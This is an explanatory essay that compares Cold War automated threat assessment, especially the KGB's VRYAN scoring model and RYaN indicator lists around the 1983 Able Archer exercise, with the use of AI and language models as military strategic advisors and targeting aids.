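# Lessons from automated threat assessment for AI strategic advisors

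## What is automated threat assessment, and what would an AI strategic advisor do?

Automated threat assessment is the use of machines to detect an attack, or to score how likely one is, and to report the result to the people who decide how to respond. It dates from the 1950s, when the United States began linking radar stations to computers that tracked approaching aircraft, to watch for Soviet bombers. Both superpowers later built networks of radars and satellites to detect missiles. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a programme, RYaN, to look for signs that a surprise nuclear attack was being prepared.

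An AI strategic advisor is a newer and less precisely defined idea than automated threat assessment. It is an AI system that interprets events, estimates an adversary's intentions or proposes options to leaders or their staff in a crisis. Both are forms of decision support, which covers any tool that informs a decision while a person formally makes it. An officer with only four minutes and one screen to go on may have very little real choice in a decision that is formally theirs.

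### Two kinds of warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and computers estimate where the missile will land. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so detection, checking and any decision to respond must all happen within that time.

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. In late 2021, for example, American intelligence agencies watched Russia mass troops near Ukraine, and the US government warned of an invasion, which came in February 2022. A plan to attack is harder to confirm than a missile in flight, which a second sensor can detect. Only a few people know the plan, and they have every reason to hide it and may not have made up their minds.

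Analysts therefore look for indicators, which are observable events they treat as evidence that someone is preparing an attack. In the Ukrainian case, American officials pointed to blood supplies moving towards the border, since an army that expects wounded soldiers needs blood. But an army on a large exercise does many of the same things as an army about to invade, and a Russian build-up in the spring of 2021 had ended without an invasion.

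Because single indicators mislead, a warning system usually combines several and applies a threshold, the level of evidence at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, which are warnings of an attack that is not happening, while raising it causes more missed attacks, which are real attacks that the system, or the people reading it, fail to recognise in time. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. People can also miss an attack that the equipment has detected. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft approaching, but the duty officer thought they were American bombers.

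### From observation to decision

Every system in this history, from a radar line to the KGB's lists of indicators, collects observations, turns them into a signal or a score, reports the result, and leaves the decision to a person.

Collection fails when a sensor breaks or mistakes something harmless for a missile, when data are out of date, or when human collectors send in only what headquarters has asked for. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites a case from conventional war, the strike of February 28, 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses it to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. The error was in targeting, not in warning of an attack, but the weakness is the same because later calculations cannot correct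 an observation that was wrong at the start.

In the second step, a rule or computer program turns the observations into a short, usable result, such as "missile detected" or a number on a scale. The designers may have set the threshold badly or given heavy weight to an indicator that means little. The score depends on their assumptions about the enemy, which a reader can't see from the number alone.

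Many errors arise in reporting. As a report moves up through successive offices, people leave out the analyst's doubts and change "possible" to "likely". Equipment can also corrupt a report in transit. In 1980, a faulty computer chip in the American warning system produced reports of missiles that no sensor had detected.

A leader then decides, and may believe a false alarm or dismiss a real one. Time pressure makes both mistakes more likely. The leader should also consider the wider situation at this step. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that judging whether the launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military context that an AI system may lack. The leader has usually seen only the report, which makes earlier mistakes hard to catch.

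### Three jobs for an AI advisor

The AI systems now under discussion as advisors are mostly large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Developers train a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, on a huge body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model builds its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Nobody writes down the rules that lead from question to answer, so the same model can condense a diplomatic cable, translate an intercepted call and draft a plan. For the same reason, rewording a question can change the answer, and a false statement can be as fluent as a true one. Developers can also connect a model to databases and other software so that it carries out a task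 of many steps by itself, which makes it an agent.

Suppose troops gather near a border and a headquarters receives several thousand reports in a day. Its staff could give a language model any of three jobs.

It could *summarise and filter* the reports, cutting them to two pages with the urgent items at the top. Anyone with time can check a summary against the originals, but omissions are harder to catch because someone who reads only the two pages can't tell that a report was left out.

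An AI strategic advisor could *estimate intentions*, such as whether a neighbour is about to invade, bluffing, or holding an exercise. This is strategic warning, with all the same difficulties. The other side may not have decided yet, and the staff learn the right answer too late to use it to check the estimate.

Or it could *propose options*, such as putting forces on alert, telephoning the other government, or waiting a day. The list shapes the decision, because decision-makers may never consider an option it omits. Each option also depends on a guess about how the adversary will react, so a mistaken estimate of the adversary's intentions carries over into the advice. Cold War warning systems generally stopped at the report, but a machine that proposes options also takes part in the fourth step.

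### What militaries use in late 2026

Militaries use AI on a large scale for the first of these jobs and in a narrow form for the third. The evidence on the second is much weaker. Most public information concerns the United States, which used AI heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 war against Iran.

The main tool is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. The platform puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software draws a box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. Language models were added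 later, and Palantir's tools let users ask them questions in ordinary English and run analyses on uploaded documents.

Senior US officials have confirmed that the military uses AI to sift data. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools were helping his forces sort vast amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Two months later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He wrote that Maven had more than 50,000 users and gave everyone from operators in the field to the President the same view of events. By September every US combatant command was using it to analyse intelligence and operations data, according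 to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

Civilian intelligence has moved in the same direction, but more cautiously. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports on a speech in which the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025.

These statements are good evidence that the tools are in use, but weaker evidence that they work well. They come from the people who run the programmes, who mostly cite speed as the measure of success. Stanley's testimony describes targeting time falling "from days into seconds" but gives no error rate.

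Maven also proposes options, but only for how to strike a target. Once a user has picked the target, an algorithm suggests and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, according to CSIS's description of the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A strategic advisor would face the broader questions of whether to strike the target and what the enemy would do next.

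The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has announced a more ambitious project in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Much of the announcement is in the future tense, and the department promises testing throughout development. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects that were due to hold first demonstrations by July 2026. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had missed that deadline and had not said where the projects stood. For now Agent Network counts as a plan, as does an "agentic" command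 project that Stanley described as in joint development with US European Command.

The evidence that AI already estimates intentions comes largely from one former official. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, as CSIS recounts. He was describing what the models can do, and his account does not establish how often anyone relies on them for this, or for which decisions. The CIA plans to use AI for related work. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, the headline conclusions of an intelligence assessment, but would not do the analysts' thinking.

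CSIS states that models made by the company Anthropic powered Maven's language functions up to the spring of 2026. The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in choosing targets in Iran is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but they rely on a newspaper account. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes the claim to press reporting. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks, partly to support decision-making.

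Much less is public about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The only current nuclear use they name is NC3 cybersecurity. According to Agahi, American early warning is already semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data.

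In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, Agahi writes. The Pentagon is also seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence, as Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, has spoken of AI that would provide strategic warning by flagging signs of change long before a human analyst could. He also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies into service, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

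In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, journalist Daniel Boguslaw argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks that AI is already entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch, so that American forces could stop missiles on the ground by sabotage, cyber attack or air strike. This is an inference, and the article reports no official confirmation. If it is right, these would be the modern systems most similar to RYaN.

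### Why compare them with older systems?

An AI advisor in a crisis would have roughly the same role as the old warning systems, which was to interpret a mass of uncertain observations for a leader with little time. Those systems were in use for decades, and investigators and historians have since studied many of their failures in detail. Military headquarters have used language models for a few years at most, largely in secret.

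The builders of nuclear warning systems could also never test them against a real attack, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. They learned about errors mainly from false alarms. Anyone who asks a language model whether a nuclear rival is about to strike has the same problem. But targeting results can be checked, because Maven's users can watch on video what a strike has done and correct the next one. Maven's record in Iran, good or bad, is therefore a weak guide to how well a language model would judge intentions.

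The comparison is limited because the machines work differently. The older systems applied fixed rules, so the same inputs gave the same output, and after a false alarm engineers could trace the fault to a part, a program or a badly chosen weight. These systems also reported a count of incoming missiles without explaining why an enemy would attack that day, so the officers on duty had to ask themselves whether the warning made sense.

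A language model produces a judgement and reasons for it. Unlike a fixed rule, it can take into account a scheduled exercise or a conciliatory speech. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the judgement, and an officer who receives a plausible explanation with the alarm has less reason to stop and look for one. Kane and Chaudhry have a similar worry about targeting, where operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

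They also contrast the narrow AI systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which each do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. On that schedule, an officer who has just learned one model's weak points may already be working with its successor, whereas a radar station's crew could spend years learning what their equipment tended to get wrong.

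## How did the KGB turn fear of a surprise attack into indicators and a score?

In the 1970s the KGB built a computer model, VRYAN, that scored Soviet power against American power. From 1981 it also gave its officers stationed abroad lists of indicators to watch for, in a programme called RYaN. In Russian, RYaN stands for "nuclear missile attack", and the V adds the word "surprise". Some accounts use one name for both, but the model and the lists are worth separating because they worked differently and had different faults.

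Both stemmed from a worry that warning of a missile attack would come too late to be useful. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates how much warning the Soviet Union would have had. Before the early 1980s, Soviet radars probably gave about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles. New radars and satellites raised that to about 30 minutes. In late 1983, NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, which by Soviet calculations cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Pershing II could not have reached Moscow from its planned sites in West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with an extra 700 kilometres of range.

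Probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise a nuclear launch, and after confirming an attack they might have had ten minutes to confer, agree and give the order. Strategic warning, which meant detecting preparations before an attack began, would give them more time. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, found the text of an Andropov speech in Ukrainian KGB files. In it, he described the KGB's "main objective" as not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

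### The VRYAN model

The Advisory Board's report is the main public source on the model. KGB specialists developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979, two years before Andropov's speech. They reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that they could no longer assess the balance of power without it. Its main purpose was to identify moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first.

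The database held about 40,000 elements, each with a weight that set how much it counted in the total. The elements reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts judged decisive in the Second World War. A KGB unit of about 200 people entered new data, with help from economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The software reduced all this to one number, and the Politburo reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

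The designers set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100, so the Soviet score was in effect a percentage of American power. They considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. Some in the KGB had hoped that technological progress would push the score up, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. If it fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

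One passage of the report contains a stronger claim, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of crossing the threshold. The words introducing this claim are redacted, so readers can't tell who made it or how firmly. The Advisory Board itself found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and it treated the model's influence on the leaders as an open question.

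The rest of the account also needs some caution. The American government released the report in 2015 with many passages missing, including the sources for several statements about the model. The description uses the word "reportedly" throughout, and the reviewers had not seen the individual data elements. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, provides some support. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer write in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that he described a large computer model that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors, although he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. It seems very likely that a weighted model of this kind existed, but the exact thresholds are less certain because they rest on intelligence reporting that outsiders cannot check.

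### What the score could and could not show

The formula is not public, but any index of this type depends heavily on its weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is a weighted average of only two factors, with Soviet military strength at 90% of the American level and the Soviet economy at 40%. Equal weights give a score of 65, which counts as safe. With the same percentages, giving the economy three-quarters of the weight lowers the score to 52.5, and giving it nine-tenths lowers it to 45, the actual score for 1984.

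The decision to take the weights from the Second World War therefore mattered a great deal. That war lasted years, and manpower, fuel and factory output did much to decide it. A country considering a nuclear first strike has to ask how many of its enemy's warheads would survive to hit back. The Advisory Board reports that American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. That would have been disastrous for the war plan, but some 1,500 warheads would still be a very strong deterrent, which a comparison of total national power measures poorly.

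A bigger problem was the KGB analysts' premise that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model could at best measure superiority. The analysts assumed the link to an attack, and no amount of data on budgets or currency reserves could have disproved it. Nor could they tell from experience whether the danger began at a score of 40, at 20 or at no level at all. The nearest thing to a test went against the premise, since the United States did not attack while it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted until 1949, or in the years afterwards when it had a large lead.

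Andropov himself gave another reading in a private talk in 1981 with Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). According to the Stasi's note of the conversation, quoted by Schaefer and colleagues, he said the Americans wanted superiority to "check" the Soviet Union and then declare "checkmate" without a war, though he added that he might be wrong. On that view, a score of 45 was a sign of years of diplomatic pressure, which calls for a very different response from an imminent missile strike.

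The premise also meant that a stagnating Soviet economy could look like a growing threat of war, whether or not anyone in Washington was planning one. Leaders who saw only the combined score could not tell whether it had fallen because of new American missiles, which arms talks might limit, or because of poor growth at home, which arms talks could not fix. The single threshold made this worse. A fall from 41 to 39 might reflect only a revised production estimate, but it would have changed the message from "worrying" to "we cannot guarantee the country's security". Whether one state attacks another depends on much else, such as whether there is a crisis, what its allies will accept and what it thinks the other side is about to do. Some of these factors may have been among the 40,000 elements, but leaders could not see them in the total.

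### What the agents had to look for

The indicator lists bore more directly on intentions because they covered what Western governments were doing. Andropov set up a special institute inside the KGB to draw up the requirements and gave it until November 1981, although it protested that it needed more time. According to the Advisory Board, some officers in the field thought the rush had produced poorly conceived requirements.

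In February 1983 headquarters sent its stations in Western capitals more urgent instructions. Fischer (1997) quotes from the London copy in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA's history centre. The stations were to watch continually for signs of a decision to use nuclear weapons or of immediate preparations to do so. Headquarters reasoned, sensibly enough, that even a secret decision to attack would require consultations and practical steps, some of which an observer might detect.

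The London station had to cover government, military, intelligence and civil defence sites, consultations between the United States and its allies, and the communications networks that would carry orders in a nuclear war. A list attached to the document set out seven "immediate" and thirteen "prospective" tasks. Officers were to identify likely evacuation sites and shelters, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the places where leaders would take nuclear decisions. They were also to monitor the heads of churches and banks. Gordievsky passed the document to the British and later published it, but he reproduced only the first page in Russian and gave the rest in English translation. Schaefer and colleagues explain that Czech, Bulgarian and East German files have since backed up his account.

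A much fuller list survives in the Stasi's archive because the KGB shared it with its East German partners. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) has three levels. The top level consists of tasks, such as uncovering a political decision to attack. Each task is broken down into the measures that such a decision would involve, such as extraordinary meetings of the US National Security Council. Each measure is then broken down into specific signs, such as an unusual number of official cars in the White House car park. Items at each lower level are easier for an agent to see but have more possible explanations.

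The catalogue covers five areas. Agents were to note *political* signs such as former presidents arriving in Washington, officials leaving a dinner early and all at once, and the President meeting the press less often. *Military* signs included bans on leave, nuclear submarines hurrying out of port, and maintenance crews leaving the launch pads of long-range missiles. Signs involving *intelligence services* included visa refusals for Soviet officials, the sudden destruction of papers in Western embassies in Moscow, and the cancellation of amateur radio licences across the United States.

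For *civil defence*, agents watched for blood donation campaigns, especially in suburbs and rural areas, and for hospitals discharging as many patients as possible. The catalogue also lists the closure of the largest museums, possibly on the pretext of repairs. The *economic* signs included banks moving their assets to Switzerland, the telephone company AT&T moving its headquarters to an underground shelter in New Jersey, and farmers slaughtering livestock on a large scale and storing the meat.

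By 1986 there were 292 indicators. Schaefer and Jones take this as the size of the KGB's catalogue, whereas Fischer takes it as the size of the East German catalogue modelled on it. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them, or 77%, "though to varying degree". Fischer observes in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that it is unclear what this meant. The figure shows roughly how much of the list the Stasi thought it could watch, but not how well it watched or what it saw.

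### Running a NATO exercise through the list

NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge every year. In 1983, that year's series ended with Able Archer, a rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Historians still dispute how it affected Soviet leaders. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, reconstructed the events from declassified military records. The Advisory Board adds that some American aircraft practised handling nuclear warheads, using dummies, and a document released by the National Security Archive describes messages that moved NATO forces through a series of alert levels on paper. None of this was preparation for an attack. The table compares these events with items in the 1984 catalogue. Because the catalogue dates from a year after the exercise, the comparison tests the design of the list and doesn't show what KGB officers reported in 1983.

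| What NATO forces did in autumn 1983 | Matching item in the KGB catalogue |
|---|---|
| Flew about 16,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence | Mass transport of forces by air from the United States to Europe |
| Moved exercise staff to an alternate war headquarters | Staffs moving to forward and reserve command centres |
| Wore gas masks and chemical suits | Issue of protective gear against weapons of mass destruction |
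| Sent messages raising the alert level, on paper | Start of the NATO alert system |
| Rehearsed a request to use nuclear weapons, with small teams in Washington and London taking part | Nuclear consultations within NATO, and a request to use nuclear weapons |
| Taxied aircraft out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads | Removal of nuclear weapons from storage and their issue to units |

An eavesdropper or a man with binoculars could not always tell that the airlift was real and the nuclear request was fictional. An American after-action report that Jones cites recorded that even participants repeatedly and mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes", and it expressed concern about what a listener might infer.

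Learning that all this was an exercise would not have settled the matter, because the catalogue treats exercises in opposite ways. It lists the "preparation and implementation of extensive exercises" as itself a sign of rising readiness, and it tells agents to look out for troops who stay in training areas "under the pretext" of exercising. But it counts unusual activity among NATO staffs, and unusually frequent intelligence summaries from NATO's situation room, only if a large command exercise does not explain them.

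The suspicion that an exercise could hide an attack had some basis. The Soviet Union had itself moved troops into Czechoslovakia in June 1968, ostensibly for an exercise, and invaded in August. In November 1983 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, acknowledged in Pravda that his side could not tell a NATO exercise from an actual attack, according to the History News Network. The catalogue lists this danger but gives the agent no way to tell the two apart.

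Comparing each autumn with the one before would have partly solved this problem. An airlift that takes place every year is weak evidence of this year's intentions, whereas a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, which NATO did introduce in 1983, at least warrants closer examination. Some of the catalogue's items do specify activity that is "more than usual", but many require only that something has happened, and those would have been met every year. People who knew the calendar could correct for this. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), one of its monthly reports, correctly describes that year's Able Archer as a command staff exercise and gives its dates.

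### Faults in the list

The catalogue lists only signs that would point to an attack, and none that would point away from one. For instance, it includes the evacuation of American soldiers' families from Europe, but not those families staying and enrolling their children in school for the next term. Agents could report that an indicator was absent, and in later years many reports said that nothing unusual was happening. But when several indicators appeared together, the list contained no contrary signs to weigh against them. Innocent explanations could even make things look worse. A museum that closed for repairs matched the indicator, and the catalogue already listed repairs as a possible pretext.

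It also listed some indicators twice. Leave bans, protective gear and extra guards appear in the sections on both American and NATO forces, and refusals of invitations appear under both the American and the allied governments. One order from a NATO commander could therefore produce half a dozen matches that looked like separate evidence.

Some indicators may have measured the effects of RYaN itself. The 1983 instructions told officers to recruit new agents and put selected targets under surveillance, as Fischer describes. A Western security service that noticed would probably follow Soviet officials more closely, restrict their travel and expel a few of them. The catalogue lists all of these responses as indicators of an attack, so the KGB was likely to find more indicators as it searched harder.

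### How Western lists compared

American intelligence agencies had been compiling such lists since about 1948, and theirs grew long and detailed too. The agencies drew on what any army has to do before it attacks, on Soviet military doctrine, and on what Soviet forces had done in earlier crises. The earlier crises were especially valuable. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, analysts could revise their lists based on a real Soviet mobilisation.

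The KGB had no past example to learn from, because the United States had never prepared a nuclear first strike. Fischer suggests in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that its researchers relied instead on Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and that they assumed the West would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would. He gives the slaughter of cattle and the stockpiling of oil as examples. This would explain why some indicators on the list seem to suit a war that takes months to start.

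American warning specialists also came to expect less of indicator lists. Even a major mobilisation would involve only some of the listed items, and intelligence collectors would see only some of those. In the specialists' experience, ticking off items had never produced a warning. They still valued drawing up the list, because it forced analysts to think through how an enemy would go to war. In a crisis, they preferred a chronology that showed how events fitted together. A good chronology included American actions, because a strange Soviet move might be a reaction to one.

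That last piece of advice was hard to follow. Many American officials told the Advisory Board that they had been unable to match secret American activity with possible Soviet responses. According to a 1984 intelligence estimate on the war scare, which Fischer quotes, nobody had compared the two sides' simultaneous actions in detail. The attitude behind the lists was also similar. American warning analysts were supposed to presume that an adversary would try to surprise them, and to hold on to the alarming explanation until they could rule it out. But their colleagues often thought them alarmist and argued the other side.

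### Was the catalogue reasonable?

Nate Jones argues in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational and effective than earlier accounts did. Those accounts relied on Gordievsky's shorter list, in which the blood banks and the churchmen stand out. Jones is surely right about many of the items, since any intelligence service would want to know if crews were loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. He notes that RYaN's watchers had discovered two presidential aircraft equipped to operate in a nuclear war, part of a secret American plan to keep the government running. He also cites a partly declassified document showing that the CIA was preparing its own indicator list for its station chiefs.

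Fischer, in the same collection, calls the framework anachronistic. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert, and the rest could get ready at short notice. A government that wanted surprise above all could attack with the forces that were already prepared, without first closing its museums. A real surprise attack might then have matched few of the 292 indicators, while a routine autumn exercise matched many.

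Both can be right, since a list of mostly sensible items can still make a poor test. Agents could check the observations in the catalogue, but it lacked a method for getting from them to a conclusion. Fischer found no sign of numerical weights or a ranking, and it is unclear from the documents how many indicators would have amounted to a warning. The computer model had precise weights and a threshold, but it rested on a premise that nobody could check.

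In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told the East Germans that the indicators had to be "complemented, revised, and made more precise". He also raised the problem of being deceived by the indicators. The two services hoped computers would help process the reports, but their files mention trouble with the software and algorithms, which Fischer believes they never resolved.

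## Did RYaN raise Soviet leaders' fears or only repeat them?

Oleg Gordievsky, Britain's agent in the KGB's London station, called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Nate Jones sets out Gordievsky's account in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, so KGB headquarters told its officers abroad to report signs of one. The officers sent alarming information even when they doubted it. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more.

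If Gordievsky was right, RYaN made Soviet leaders more afraid. But they were afraid before it began, and its reports may only have repeated their fears without changing what they believed or did. The evidence for a feedback loop between fears and reports is fairly good inside the KGB but much thinner for the Politburo, where the answer matters most.

### Reporting from London

Most of the detail comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which drew on Gordievsky's debriefing. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Headquarters had never before required such "negative" reports. A long run of them could have broken the loop, since it would have been evidence that nobody was preparing an attack.

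None of the political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was close, and two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

The London station reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on the list. In March 1984 headquarters praised the station's work and singled out the blood donor report as especially interesting. That month the head of the station had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. The station had found the story in a British newspaper, but it sent the cable as top priority, marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

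KGB stations did not normally name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that the Greenham Common cable came from a newspaper. Moscow also sent material to the stations. It once told its London station that a NATO document about better communications in a crisis was a further significant sign of preparations for an attack.

American agencies may have added to the problem. The FBI told the Advisory Board that the United States had used double agents to pass on some military material that could be read as showing that it intended to strike first.

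The best-documented London reports date from about four months after the NATO exercise of November 1983, so they cannot explain Soviet behaviour during it. However, they show how the system handled weak evidence.

### What each person stood to lose

The London station often missed its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow repeatedly sent reminders. Officers could therefore expect to be chased if they had nothing to report and praised if they sent a story about blood donors. The released text of the Advisory Board's review mentions no punishment for an honest report of "nothing", so the pressure may have been fairly mild, but all of it encouraged officers to find something to report. Station heads had more at risk, because RYaN was the personal project of Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982. The foreign minister later ordered ambassadors not to obstruct the work.

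At headquarters, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of foreign intelligence, and several of his senior officers had become strong supporters of the programme. Many of the KGB's specialists on the United States reportedly had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but pressing those reservations would have meant contradicting their chief on the subject he cared about most. By mid-1984 jobs were also at stake, because the KGB had set aside 300 posts for a new RYaN division.

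The allied services had to consider their standing with Moscow. After Andropov visited Prague to complain about the weak Czechoslovak response, the Czechoslovak interior minister told his Politburo that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later. The head of the KGB programme later called Czechoslovak officers' reporting on the American civil defence agency "priceless". Fischer writes in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues that some in East Germany thought Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, used the alert to expand his own power.

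The leaders remembered June 1941, when Hitler's invasion caught the Soviet Union unprepared. For them, a missed attack would have been catastrophic, while a false alarm that led to no action would have done little harm. Everyone below them, down to the junior officer with the radio, faced the same imbalance. It was enough to make reports lean towards alarm, even if everyone was honest and nobody was especially frightened.

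### Did the reports influence the Politburo?

The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports from the VRYAN model, which are the most direct link between RYaN and the top leaders. The Advisory Board suspected that these reports were unusually influential. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and a model that was supposed to measure the balance of power may have seemed scientific to them. In a secret 1988 annex, American analysts thought the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

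These guesses about how people reacted are reasonable, but the Advisory Board itself called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear". An engineering education could also have made a leader suspicious of Soviet computers. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted in 1985 that American systems had mistaken flocks of geese for missiles, and he wanted his government to be just as wary of its own systems.

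The evidence from Soviet leaders' private remarks is mixed. In May 1983 Andropov asked Andrei Gromyko, the Politburo's foreign policy veteran, about American intentions. According to Schaefer and colleagues, Gromyko replied that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would also hold them back. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who thought a sudden attack was possible, as the National Security Archive (2018) recounts. If so, Andropov, who had started RYaN, was also the leader most receptive to its reports.

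### The alert during Able Archer

The case for real danger rests mainly on Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise that ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November, he could not remember which, Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe. The telegrams reported an alert at American bases that had not happened, and implied that it might mean the countdown to a nuclear first strike had begun.

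Soviet forces had already reacted by then. The Advisory Board reports that air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. It flew more than 36 of those missions, significantly more than in earlier years.

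The air force stopped flying at least four days before the telegram, so replies to the telegram cannot have caused the alert. Earlier RYaN reports might have contributed, but when Jones wrote about the Stasi files, historians had no RYaN report from that November to check. The telegram is better evidence that headquarters was already worried and was passing a false report down to the people it relied on for observations.

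### The case that there was no war scare

The most detailed attack on this story is the historian Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet files. He argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and could not have set off an alarm. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had not yet been made. The KGB housed the work in a research institute, and until early 1985 officials called it a "problem" to solve. The Stasi began systematic collection only after an order from Mielke in February 1985.

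Miles also found that Warsaw Pact observers understood the exercise well. An East German military briefing described the scenario in advance, including NATO's simulated use of nuclear weapons, and explained that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. The Stasi's best agent at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.

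The Politburo's behaviour is an even stronger argument. It held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came before it. Several senior officers denied that anyone had expected an attack. By Miles's account, the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when frightened commanders would probably have kept it in place.

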